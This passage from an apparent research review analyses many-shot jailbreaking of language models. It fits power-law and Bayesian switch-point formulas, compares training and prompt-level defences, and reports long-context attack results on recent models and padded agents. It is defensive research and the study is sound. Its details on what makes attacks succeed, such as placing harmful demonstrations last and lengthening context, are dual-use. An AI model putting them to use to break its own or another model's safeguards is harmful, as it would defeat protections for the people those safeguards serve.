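Even if the exponent never changes, training is enough, at least against this attack, when n* is larger than the number of demonstrations that fit in the window. With K at zero, a window ten times as long requires the intercept C to be 10^α times as high to give the same protection. That is about 3.2 times for an exponent of 0.5 and 1.26 times for an exponent of 0.1. Anthropic accepted that a higher intercept might be enough for models with bounded windows, but noted that combining attacks lowers it again. Growth in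 the largest windows has stalled since early 2025, which makes this approach more promising than it would have looked in 2024, although windows had already grown tenfold from Claude 2.0's 100,000 tokens to a million.

A different training method might still change the exponent. Anthropic's results did not rule this out, and the company said that qualitative changes to fine-tuning might work better, though probably with side effects. Several groups have since tried to find such a method.

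### Later training defences

Within months, Meta reported success with fine-tuning much like Anthropic's. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training on examples of safe behaviour that followed unsafe demonstrations effectively neutralized attacks using as many as 256 demonstrations, with little or no increase in wrongful refusals. The paper gives no exponent, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the benchmarks are internal to Meta.

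Outside tests of the smallest model in that family are less encouraging. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 48 demonstrations, and about 45% of its answers to one set of harmful requests were inappropriate. Model size may explain some of the difference. Meta's published safety results focus on the 405-billion-parameter version, and Meta notes that smaller models need a larger proportion of safety data.

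Ackerman and Panickssery then fine-tuned the 8B model, and their results are the clearest evidence against a fixed exponent. Panickssery had also worked on the Anthropic paper. The two used about 4,000 training examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of the attacks used imitations of the model's real markers for who is speaking. An attacker would need such imitations if the developer removed the real markers from user input, which is known as input sanitization.

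Fine-tuning flattened the curve. Ackerman and Panickssery measured the slope as the change in the average per-token log score for each doubling of the demonstrations. With imitation markers, the slope went from −0.013 to +0.005 for insults, and from slightly negative to about zero or just above for two sets of harmful requests. On the remaining set it only became less negative, going from −0.022 to −0.013.

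The model's behaviour also changed. With real markers and the longest attacks, between 96% and 100% of the fine-tuned model's answers were appropriate on every test set. On the insult test, only 3% to 4% had been appropriate before fine-tuning. The model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it wrongly refused fewer acceptable requests than before. These results weaken the worry that suppressing harmful imitation must also suppress useful imitation. The model's style did get somewhat worse, since in long ordinary conversations two judge models preferred the original model's answers by more than two to one.

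Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation markers for their success where Anthropic's training had failed. Without the markers, their training did not generalize beyond its own examples. Attack length may matter just as much. They trained on attacks of 8 to 65 demonstrations and tested on up to 48, within the range their model had seen, whereas Anthropic tested well outside its training range. The two results are compatible if training flattens the curve over the lengths it covers and the slope returns beyond them. Training would then have to include attacks about as long as the context window, and at a million tokens each example would take a great deal of compute.

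Their measure also leaves some doubt about whether K or α changed. The slope describes the whole score, including the floor K, so a higher K or a smaller α would flatten it. Either change would be an improvement. But on the set where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, and a million-token window holds about thirty times as much text.

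Other training methods have reduced success rates, but no one has measured their effect on the exponent. Chen and colleagues compared MTSA, which uses reinforcement learning, with MUSE, which uses direct preference optimization. Both fine-tune models on multi-turn conversations. On HarmBench, the many-shot success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.5% to 28.0% with MTSA and 25.0% with MUSE. Against Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 39.5% to 16.5% with MTSA and 14.5% with MUSE.

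It is unclear how many demonstrations these figures refer to. Chen and colleagues label them as results for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they give 63.5% as Llama's peak, at 64, and 39.5% as Qwen's rate at 256. The side effects were also worse than in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment. MUSE raised Llama's wrongful refusals from 9% to 28% on one test of harmless requests and from 8% to 17% on another.

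Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well despite harmful disturbances to its activations. The developer searches for these disturbances instead of the harmful inputs used in ordinary adversarial training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested the method on a range of attacks, including many-shot prompts combined with an optimized string of text. Before the training, that combination succeeded 20.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 16.5% against Llama 3 8B. A version that included this training had the best average results across attacks, but that average doesn't measure how resistance changes with prompt length.

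Training a model to reason before it answers may help it resist many-shot attacks, even if the training includes no examples of them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no training against many-shot prompts. On arithmetic problems, the demonstrations pushed the models towards wrong answers. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed length, success fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. On requests for harmful help, many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time. On a reworded version of those requests, the rate reached 25%, and more reasoning did not clearly lower it. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about which answers broke the rules.

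The small Qwen3 model, by contrast, gave unsafe answers more often when it reasoned. Reasoning probably helps only when a model knows the rules and can apply them. Reasoning also gives attackers a new target, because a prompt that cuts it short removes much of the benefit. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.

None of this is a general solution. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adversarial training as the basic defence against jailbreaks but "not a silver bullet", and says the equivalent problem in image recognition has remained largely unsolved for a decade. Forecasts should treat the exponent as something training can change, at least in small models and over the context lengths tested. No one has published a measurement of the exponent after such training at hundreds of thousands of tokens.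 Lower attack success rates on newer models do not show that the exponent has changed, because a higher intercept could also produce them.

### Defences that change the prompt

Anthropic had more success in 2024 by altering the input before the model read it. It compared two methods on prompts with 205 demonstrations, which succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the prompt reduced this rate only to 54%, while placing a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. According to the paper's main text, these requests concerned deception, but according to its appendix they were a mixture of all categories. The mixture seems more likely, since the rate for deception alone at 205 demonstrations was 73%.

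The difference between the two methods may come more from their position in the prompt than from the use of examples or warnings. Chen and colleagues added a single refused request to many-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. It lowered the attack success rate from 63.5% to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt, to 42.5% in the middle, and to 4.2% at the end, after the user's request. The last thing the model reads before answering seems to have a disproportionate effect. A single refusal at the end also stayed effective as attacks grew from 32 to 256 demonstrations.

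The drawbacks are less certain. Anthropic did not measure how its warnings affected harmless requests. Chen and colleagues found that Llama's wrongful refusals barely rose, from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on the other. But the safety reminder that Wang and colleagues added to Qwen3-8B's system prompt more than doubled its wrongful refusals, so the wording and position of such additions probably matter. Anthropic's test also used a fixed attack, whereas a determined attacker would look for demonstrations that work despite the warning.

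These methods are hard to classify as either training or monitoring. The developer adds the warning at inference, but it works only by restoring a tendency to refuse that the model learned in training. The demonstrations had suppressed that tendency without removing it.

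## Models that predict when context overrides training

Anthropic's power law describes how resistance falls as demonstrations accumulate, but not why. A second family of formulas is based on a theory of in-context learning. In this theory, a language model uses the text so far as evidence of what kind of text it is continuing, and weighs that evidence against the expectations it learned in training. If the theory is roughly right, researchers should be able to calculate how many demonstrations it takes for context to override training.

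### Training as a prior, demonstrations as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising the odds between two hypotheses in light of evidence. It multiplies the odds before the evidence (the prior) by how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, which gives the odds afterwards (the posterior). In a many-shot attack, the two hypotheses are that the assistant in the conversation complies with harmful requests and that it refuses them. Safety training sets a prior that strongly favours refusal, and each demonstration of the assistant complying shifts the odds towards compliance.

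Suppose that after training, the odds of compliance are 1 to 1,000, and each demonstration is 1.5 times as probable under compliance as under refusal. After 10 demonstrations the odds are 58 to 1,000, and after 18 compliance is more likely than refusal. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000, this takes 35 demonstrations. Training that makes compliance a thousand times less likely at the outset only about doubles the number of demonstrations required, because each demonstration multiplies the odds.

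Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula for the probability of the next demonstrated answer after n demonstrations. With two behaviours it is

p(n) = [ρ₁ P₁^(κn+1) + ρ₀ P₀^(κn+1)] / [ρ₁ P₁^(κn) + ρ₀ P₀^(κn)]

The demonstrated behaviour has prior ρ₁, and the alternative has prior ρ₀. P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of a single demonstration under each behaviour. The efficiency coefficient κ (originally K, renamed here because K is the power law's floor) sets how much evidence the model extracts from each demonstration. Arora and colleagues added it because a demonstration consists of many tokens and some demonstrations are more informative than others.

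The right-hand side is a weighted average of P₁ and P₀, with the posterior probabilities as weights. As n grows, all the weight moves to P₁ and the priors stop affecting the result. Training that changes only the priors can therefore delay the demonstrated behaviour but cannot stop it. Training that lowers P₁, the model's ability to produce the behaviour, limits how probable the behaviour can become. That limit corresponds to the floor K in Anthropic's law.

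### How well the Bayesian law predicts

Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on small models trained from scratch on synthetic strings of symbols, drawn equally often from five random processes. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and used them to predict the other 95%. The error, as a fraction of the average value, was 0.049 for the Bayesian law, 0.062 for the power law, and 0.114 for the version of the power law with an extra constant. When they fitted the formulas to whole curves, the errors were nearly identical, between 0.027 and 0.028, so the Bayesian law's advantage was in extrapolation, which is what a forecast needs. The Bayesian law also correctly recovered roughly equal priors for the five processes.

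The Bayesian law's advantage mostly disappeared on real models. Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law. A logistic curve with no theoretical basis did slightly better than both, at 0.160. These errors measure fit to observed curves, so they do not show which formula would extrapolate best on real models. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian.

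The law's parameters are more useful than its accuracy because they can show what training changed. Arora and colleagues fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning, using harmful requests from HarmBench and three sets of personality questions. The tuned model had lower priors for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the posterior rose to its maximum in both versions. Alignment had made harmful behaviour less likely at the start without making it harder to learn from context. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, from a different model family and formula, that training raised the intercept but did not change the exponent.

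This probably reflects how developers trained these models rather than a limit on what training can do. In the synthetic experiments, direct preference optimization changed more than the priors. It lowered the probabilities the models gave to typical symbols from every process, including the one it was meant to favour, and after enough of it every formula fitted worse. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change so little because developers use so much less compute for it than for pretraining. Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the curve of the same Llama model with training aimed at many-shot attacks, which in Bayesian terms means changing P₁ or κ as well as the prior.

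### The switch point

A simpler model gives the number of demonstrations directly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues write the logarithm of the odds on the demonstrated behaviour as

log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations, and b is the log of the prior odds, which is negative for a behaviour that training has suppressed. The strength of the evidence is γ, and α sets how quickly further demonstrations lose value. The remaining term covers activation steering, in which someone with access to the model's internals adds a fixed vector to its activations to push it towards or away from a behaviour. The size of the push is m, which is zero for an ordinary user, and a is the model's sensitivity to it. The probability of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). One earlier equation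 in the paper has the signs reversed, but in this version more demonstrations make the behaviour more likely, as the theory requires.

A perfect Bayesian learner would gain equal evidence from each similar demonstration, so the total would grow in proportion to N. Bigelow and colleagues discount later demonstrations to match the power law. If the nth demonstration contributes A n^(−α), the first N contribute about A N^(1−α)/(1−α), so γ stands for A/(1−α). Independent work supports some discount. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) found in simplified settings that in-context learning is at first as efficient as an optimal Bayesian estimator but becomes much less efficient in long contexts. They argue that this loss is inherent to in-context learning.

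However, the α in this formula is not interchangeable with Anthropic's exponent. Anthropic's curves for personality questions suggested exponents above 1, but an α above 1 would make the evidence term shrink as demonstrations were added.

The switch point, N*, is the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the trained one. The odds are then even and their logarithm is zero:

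a m + b + γ N^(1−α) = 0

N* = [−(a m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose m = 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. If b is −8, the model shows the behaviour about once in 3,000 tries without demonstrations, and N* is 8², or 64. If further training lowers b to −12, the rate falls to about once in 163,000 tries, and N* rises to 12², or 144. The extra training makes the behaviour about 55 times rarer without demonstrations but raises the switch point by a factor of only 2.25.

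The behaviour changes fairly abruptly around the switch point. With b at −8, the probability of the demonstrated behaviour is 2% at 16 demonstrations, 12% at 36, 50% at 64 and 88% at 100. A developer who tested this model with up to 16 demonstrations would rarely see the behaviour. But N* is not a safe limit against an attacker who can try repeatedly, because a hundred independent attempts at 16 demonstrations, a quarter of N*, would have an 84% chance of at least one success.

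With the same γ and α, keeping N* above the 2,900 or so demonstrations that fit in a million-token window would require b to be about −54, which is a prior of around 1 in 10²³ and far too small for any test to confirm. But N* also depends heavily on α. If α were 0.9 instead of 0.5, a model with b at −8 would have an N* of more than a billion demonstrations. A forecast for a particular model therefore needs measured values of α, not illustrative ones.

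### How good the fit is

Bigelow and colleagues tested their model mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set is for a persona that Llama does not normally adopt, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. The questions ask whether Llama would say a given statement, and the demonstrations give the persona's answers. The researchers used up to 128 demonstrations and 33 steering strengths, and recorded the probabilities Llama assigned to "Yes" and "No".

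The correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.97. It was also 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98. The formula also worked on a task without personas, in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news (0.96).

These numbers are impressive, but they don't measure the kind of prediction a safety forecast would make. The held-out data used new steering strengths but the same range of demonstrations as the fit. A correlation of 0.97 shows that the formula can predict how steering moves the switch point, but not that a fit to 16 demonstrations could locate a switch point at 1,000. Arora and colleagues came closer to testing this when they predicted the last 95% of each curve, but they used synthetic data and a different formula.

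The steering term also has limits. Very strong steering made the answers converge on chance regardless of the demonstrations, and steering had no clear effect on at least one other small model, Phi-4-mini.

### From yes-or-no personas to frontier models

Yes-or-no questions suit the theory unusually well because the answer is a single token, any competent model can produce it, and every demonstration supports the same hypothesis. A harmful request usually calls for a long answer, which the model might begin and then abandon, or might not know how to give. Bigelow and colleagues list the restriction to two-sided concepts as a limitation and leave larger and more capable models to future work.

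Some evidence suggests that the Bayesian picture extends beyond these questions. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences from 40 random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would keep updating the probability of each hidden state as the sequence went on. The researchers used linear probes to recover these probabilities from the models' activations, and the best fits explained 83% to 99% of the variance. When they replaced that part of the activations with the correct values, the models' predictions stayed about as good as before, while control replacements made them much worse. The models appear to compute something close to Bayesian beliefs and to use them, at least for abstract sequences.

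*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same log-odds formula to a different task, where models learn the hidden structure behind a sequence. It adds two parameters, for accuracy before and after the switch. The second would matter for safety if training could cap the rate of harmful compliance after the switch at, say, 10%. A model past N* would then comply 10% of the time instead of almost always. Bigelow and colleagues' version has no such cap, so it would overstate the danger for that model.

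Results for frontier models suggest that the same demonstrations can be much stronger evidence for one model than for another. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in-context emergent misalignment, in which a few narrow examples of bad behaviour change a model's answers to unrelated questions. They kept the harmful answers fixed and varied only whether the prompt presented them as demonstrations to continue, evidence, earlier assistant messages or tool output. On one Gemini model, presenting them as demonstrations raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30 to 32 percentage points. Several other frontier and open models showed no gap between framings. In the switch-point formula, γ would have to depend on both the framing and the model, and a value measured on Llama 3.1 8B may not help much in predicting either effect elsewhere.

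Chen and colleagues found much lower many-shot success rates on larger models than on the 8B Llama. At 256 demonstrations, their attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. If these models have a switch point for an average request in that test, it lies above 256 demonstrations. However, the rates were still rising with the number of demonstrations, and some individual requests may have much lower switch points than the average.

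Ordinary long inputs are also difficult because they are rarely lists of matching examples. *Stories in Space* (2026) points out that earlier work on in-context learning mostly used such lists, which produce steady learning in one direction. In a story, a model's estimate of a character can rise and then fall as the plot develops. An agent's history probably resembles a story more than a list, since it mixes refusals, harmless help and tool results. The switch-point formula would need to include a running total of evidence for and against compliance, and no one has yet fitted such a formula to safety behaviour.

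### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues offer a rival account, interpreting activation drift as a sign that a long run of demonstrations acts as a brief round of training whose effects last for one conversation. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 16, the activations for a harmful request moved from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. They measured this at the request's last token, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, along the two directions in which ordinary harmful and harmless prompts varied most.

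Their mathematical argument has two steps. The first, which builds on earlier theory, shows that reading a token can have the same effect on a layer's output as a small change to that layer's weights. The second asks how much such a change would move the activations Z for a request x, if it matched a step of fine-tuning on N harmful examples with losses L₁ to L_N:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) ∇Lᵢ

The gradients (∇) measure how the activations and losses respond to small changes in the weights, and η is the step size. This is a first-order approximation, so it keeps only the part of the shift that is proportional to η.

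The approximation is most reliable when the shift is small, but an attack succeeds only when the shift is large enough to move a request from one region to another. Because the formula also divides by N, sixteen similar demonstrations would move the activations about as far as one, unless η grows with the number of demonstrations. So the formula, as written, gives a direction for the drift but does not explain why the drift continues. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out architectural details and the effects of particular alignment methods.

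In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of learning directly. They taught artificial languages to 18 open models, either by fine-tuning on example strings or by placing the strings in the context. When the models had partly learned the language, similar strings were easy or hard under both methods, but the similarity declined as the number of examples grew. Showing the examples repeatedly helped fine-tuning and harmed in-context learning. The models had no instruction tuning and at most 13 billion weights, so this is indirect evidence about refusals. Still, it suggests that in-context learning least resembles fine-tuning when there are many examples, which is the case that matters for million-token windows.

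The account did lead to an effective defence, the single refused request that Chen and colleagues add after the user's own. Their reasoning is that one refusal should produce a correction in the opposite direction, and a disproportionately large one, because safety training taught the model to treat very different harmful requests in the same way. These are the success rates on HarmBench, for many-shot attacks and for attacks that escalate gradually over several turns:

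| Model | Many-shot, no defence | Many-shot, with defence | Escalation, no defence | Escalation, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0.0% |

The defence added about 0.05 seconds to a request with 64 demonstrations. Llama's average score on seven benchmarks of harmless tasks fell only from 33.9 to 33.6, which suggests that the extra text does not simply distract the model from the user's question. The main limitations are that an automated judge scored the attacks and that no attacker tried to adapt to the defence.

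Chen and colleagues' explanation for why the defence works is less certain. They say the refusal shifts the activations on the tokens of the user's request. In a standard language model, a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so text placed after the request can't change the request's activations and can only affect what the model computes next. The idea that corrections add up also doesn't explain why position would matter, yet the same refusal did little at the start of the prompt. A competing defence that inserts ten safety examples lowered Llama's many-shot rate only to 55.0%, so one well-placed refusal did far more than ten safety examples elsewhere.

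The Bayesian formulas cannot explain this either, because they count demonstrations without regard to order, so one refusal against 32 examples of compliance should hardly change the odds. Both accounts seem to describe the slow accumulation of similar examples reasonably well, but they omit the strong influence of whatever comes last. A switch point therefore applies to attacks on a model without such a defence, and a developer who controls the end of the prompt may be able to move it a long way without any training.

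### Whether newer models learn faster from context

The switch point also depends on how efficiently a model learns from demonstrations, which could change from one generation to the next. The best evidence for a rise in efficiency comes from comparing models of different sizes. Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B began to match a persona after only a few examples, while the 8B version often needed more. Anthropic had seen the same pattern within the Claude 2.0 family. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2020 work on scaling laws as showing that larger models' predictions improve faster as context accumulates.

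A change in design can help a model use context more efficiently without making it larger. Lee and colleagues built models that stop after every 256 tokens and process those tokens again before continuing, which refines what the models have stored about them. On unfamiliar code, models that made one extra pass needed 2.10 times less context than a standard model to predict equally well, and models that made three extra passes needed 2.39 times less. The advantage grew with the length of the context. With little context, the new models did slightly worse than the standard one, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the new models rely less on what training put in their weights. If so, the design could weaken safety training. But the largest model had 1.2 billion weights and no safety training, so the design's effect on refusals is unknown.

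Training can have a similar effect. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a model with extra training for learning from many examples in one prompt. Its accuracy on prediction tasks rose by more than 15% between 8 and 512 examples, compared with about 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 4.7% for the newer GPT-5-mini. The difference between the two OpenAI models may be a small generational improvement, but the difference between models with and without this training is larger.

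Other measurements show no steady rise. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 7B learned artificial languages from context much better than Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral's 7B model did better than its 12B model. The choice of symbols affected the results, so part of the difference may come from how often those symbols appeared in each model's training data. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) measured how fast accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of examples. For Qwen3 models, this rate climbed steeply up to 4 billion weights and then levelled off. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), three examples improved the answers of 12 of 20 models. Within the Qwen family, the 1.5B, 3B, 32B and 72B models benefited, but the 0.5B, 7B and 14B models did not.

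None of these experiments estimates γ or α for harmful behaviour in successive frontier models. Rising efficiency is plausible, especially where developers want models to learn from long inputs, but it is not an established trend. Its effect on the switch point is easier to state. N* is proportional to γ^(−1/(1−α)), so with α at 0.5, doubling γ divides N* by four. These are the effects of some changes to the earlier example:

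| Change | b | γ | α | N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −8 | 1 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Lower prior | −12 | 1 | 0.5 | 144 |
| Evidence twice as strong | −8 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Slower loss of value | −8 | 1 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Faster loss of value | −8 | 1 | 0.6 | 181 |
| Lower prior and stronger evidence | −16 | 2 | 0.5 | 64 |

If a design like Lee and colleagues' made demonstrations of harmful behaviour 2.39 times as efficient, the switch point N* would fall from 64 to about 27. To restore it by changing only the prior, developers would have to lower b from −8 to about −12.4, making the behaviour roughly 80 times rarer in the absence of demonstrations. If γ doubled, keeping N* at 64 would require them to reduce the behaviour's rate without demonstrations from about once in 3,000 tries to once in 9 million.

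## Long-context tests on models of 2025 and 2026

Harmful demonstrations still weaken refusals in several recent open models, but at least one now resists them almost completely. In June 2026, Sihui Dai and Mann Patel compared four open models in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, using up to 128 demonstrations and 1,404 harmful requests from three public test sets. Llama 3.1 8B is from 2024 and allows comparison with the older experiments. GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo 3.1 32B are from 2025, and Gemma 4 31B is from 2026.

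### Mixing harmful and harmless demonstrations

In all of Dai and Patel's demonstrations the assistant helps the user, but some of the requests are harmful and the rest are ordinary. They supplied the demonstrations as earlier turns of the conversation and cut each one to 2,000 characters, so the longest inputs came to about 64,000 tokens at most. They then fitted this formula to the models' answers:

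log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b is the number of harmless ones. Adding N_b harmless demonstrations multiplies the odds of compliance by (N_b + 1)^β₂, so if β₂ is negative, they make the model refuse more often.

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | Effect of more harmful demonstrations | Effect of 31 harmless demonstrations on the odds |
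|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | Very small | × 1.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | Compliance rises | No clear change |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | Compliance rises | × 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | Compliance rises | × 0.54 |

Gemma was the most susceptible. When the last 16 of 64 demonstrations were harmful, it complied with 51.1% of the harmful requests, and when 48 of the 64 were harmful, it complied with 68.3%. Llama showed the opposite effect with 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, complying 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations. When half of the 64 were harmful, its compliance rose to 7 points above the rate with no demonstrations.

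Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma treat ordinary help as evidence of a helpful and harmless character, which includes refusing harmful requests. The result held for three sources of harmless examples. One was a set of harmful requests rewritten to be safe while keeping the same sentence structure, so differences in style or length probably don't explain the result. This is reassuring for ordinary use, since helpfulness alone doesn't seem to weaken these models' refusals over a long conversation.

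The compliance rates probably overestimate how often the models gave harmful help. Dai and Patel counted an answer as compliance whenever their classifier did not label it a refusal, even if the answer was too vague or confused to be useful.

GPT-OSS-20B is the best evidence that a fairly small model can avoid the 2024 effect. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained it against many-shot attacks. It also reasons before answering, which helped OpenAI's o1 models resist such attacks without special training. Its resistance probably isn't due to unfamiliar text, because a modified version of GPT-OSS-20B wrote the answers in the demonstrations. But its low compliance up to 128 demonstrations could still reflect a high intercept rather than a flat curve.

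Given 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, the three susceptible models complied most often when the harmful ones came last, right before the request. Moving the harmful ones to the beginning lowered compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, and placing them in the middle had almost the same effect. This fits the success of the defence that adds one refused request at the end of the prompt.

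### What preference optimization changed in OLMo

OLMo's developers publish the model's weights after each stage of training, so Dai and Patel could see which stage produced its response to harmless examples. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. β₂ was 0.092, so 31 of them multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.4. After direct preference optimization, β₂ was −0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero. The final stage, reinforcement learning, left β₂ near zero and lowered compliance overall.

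Fine-tuning had apparently left OLMo with a general habit of cooperation, which ordinary examples of help could strengthen. Preference optimization separated that habit from the decision to help with harm. Training therefore changed what OLMo inferred from part of its context, whereas the training Anthropic measured in 2024 raised the starting resistance without changing the effect of further demonstrations.

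The result does not show that preference optimization protects against harmful demonstrations, which still raised compliance in the finished model. Dai and Patel reported the coefficient for harmless examples at each stage but not the one for harmful examples, so it is unknown how much, if at all, preference optimization reduced their effect. The comparison also covers only one model family and one training recipe. Preference optimization can improve one kind of safety while weakening another. In the smaller OLMo 3 that Latif and colleagues tested, it slightly raised the rate of harmful answers to requests sent alone.

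### Inputs of up to 128,000 tokens

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested inputs twice as long as Dai and Patel's. They used six open models and 50 clearly harmful requests, having removed any that models answered when the request came alone. With harmful demonstrations and a neutral instruction, the attack succeeded at these rates:

| Model | 128 demonstrations (about 32,000 tokens) | 256 demonstrations (about 64,000 tokens) | 512 demonstrations (about 128,000 tokens) |
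|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 4% | 78% |

Nearly all of the effect appeared in the last doubling, which is hard to reconcile with the smooth curves fitted to shorter inputs. For Llama 3.1 70B, a switch-point curve with α at 0.5 that passes through the last two values would give a rate near 0.2% at 128 demonstrations, but Kim and colleagues measured 6%. The effect also had no consistent relationship with model size, since larger Qwen models were safer but the largest Llama was the only one in its family to fail.

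Kim and colleagues conclude that context length matters more than the demonstrations. When they filled the same number of tokens with fewer, longer examples or with more, shorter ones, attack success depended on the total length rather than the number of examples. Harmless material of the same length often worked as well as harmful examples, and in the Llama models it often worked better. Anthropic's 2024 experiments did not control for length in this way. Later work on retrieval does so by using random documents.

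Dai and Patel, by contrast, found that harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B safer. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues ran these comparisons with an added instruction that pushed the model to ignore its rules, while Dai and Patel used no such instruction. Kim and colleagues were therefore measuring how well a model resists a hostile instruction as the prompt grows. With the neutral instruction, even 512 harmful demonstrations had no effect on the same Llama model.

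That zero is also far below the 63.5% that Chen and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 8B. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models reliably refused. They also marked the speakers in the demonstrations with ordinary words, and demonstrations in that form may influence a model less than real earlier turns. A forecast based on either figure would depend on the design choices behind it.

They also found a problem with the measure behind Anthropic's power law. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers became steadily more probable by that measure as demonstrations accumulated, but the attack's success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. Probabilities tend to rise with longer contexts anyway, so the measure can follow a power law even when the model's behaviour hardly changes.

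The main uncertainty for million-token windows is what causes the jump at 128,000 tokens, which is about the maximum length for these models. If models become unreliable near the end of their windows, a larger window would move the problem to longer contexts. If the cause is that safety training uses short texts, the problem may begin just beyond the lengths that training covers, and a larger window would let in much more text beyond that point. Kim and colleagues had to stretch the Qwen models' handling of position to reach 128,000 tokens, which could explain those models' failures but not that of Llama 3.1 70B. Testing models with different window sizes at the same lengths would help to decide between these explanations.

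### Agents with padded histories

Agents build up long contexts in ordinary use, without anyone trying to weaken their refusals. In *When Refusals Fail* (December 2025), Tsimur Hadeliya and colleagues imitated this situation using AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools in which each harmful task has a harmless counterpart. They gave the agents 44 tasks with detailed instructions and a hint about the first step, so that difficulty would not be the main reason for failure. They padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens, or fewer for models with smaller context windows.

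| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusal of harmful tasks as random padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1,000,000 | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2,000,000 | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then rose near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens |

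The rate for Grok is a range because the paper reports two different results at 200,000 tokens, about 10% in the abstract and half the original level in the results section. The abstract also reports that the models with windows of one to two million tokens lost more than 50% of their performance by 100,000 tokens. That describes Grok well, but GPT-4.1 nano held up until about 100,000 tokens and lost half its score on harmless tasks by 200,000.

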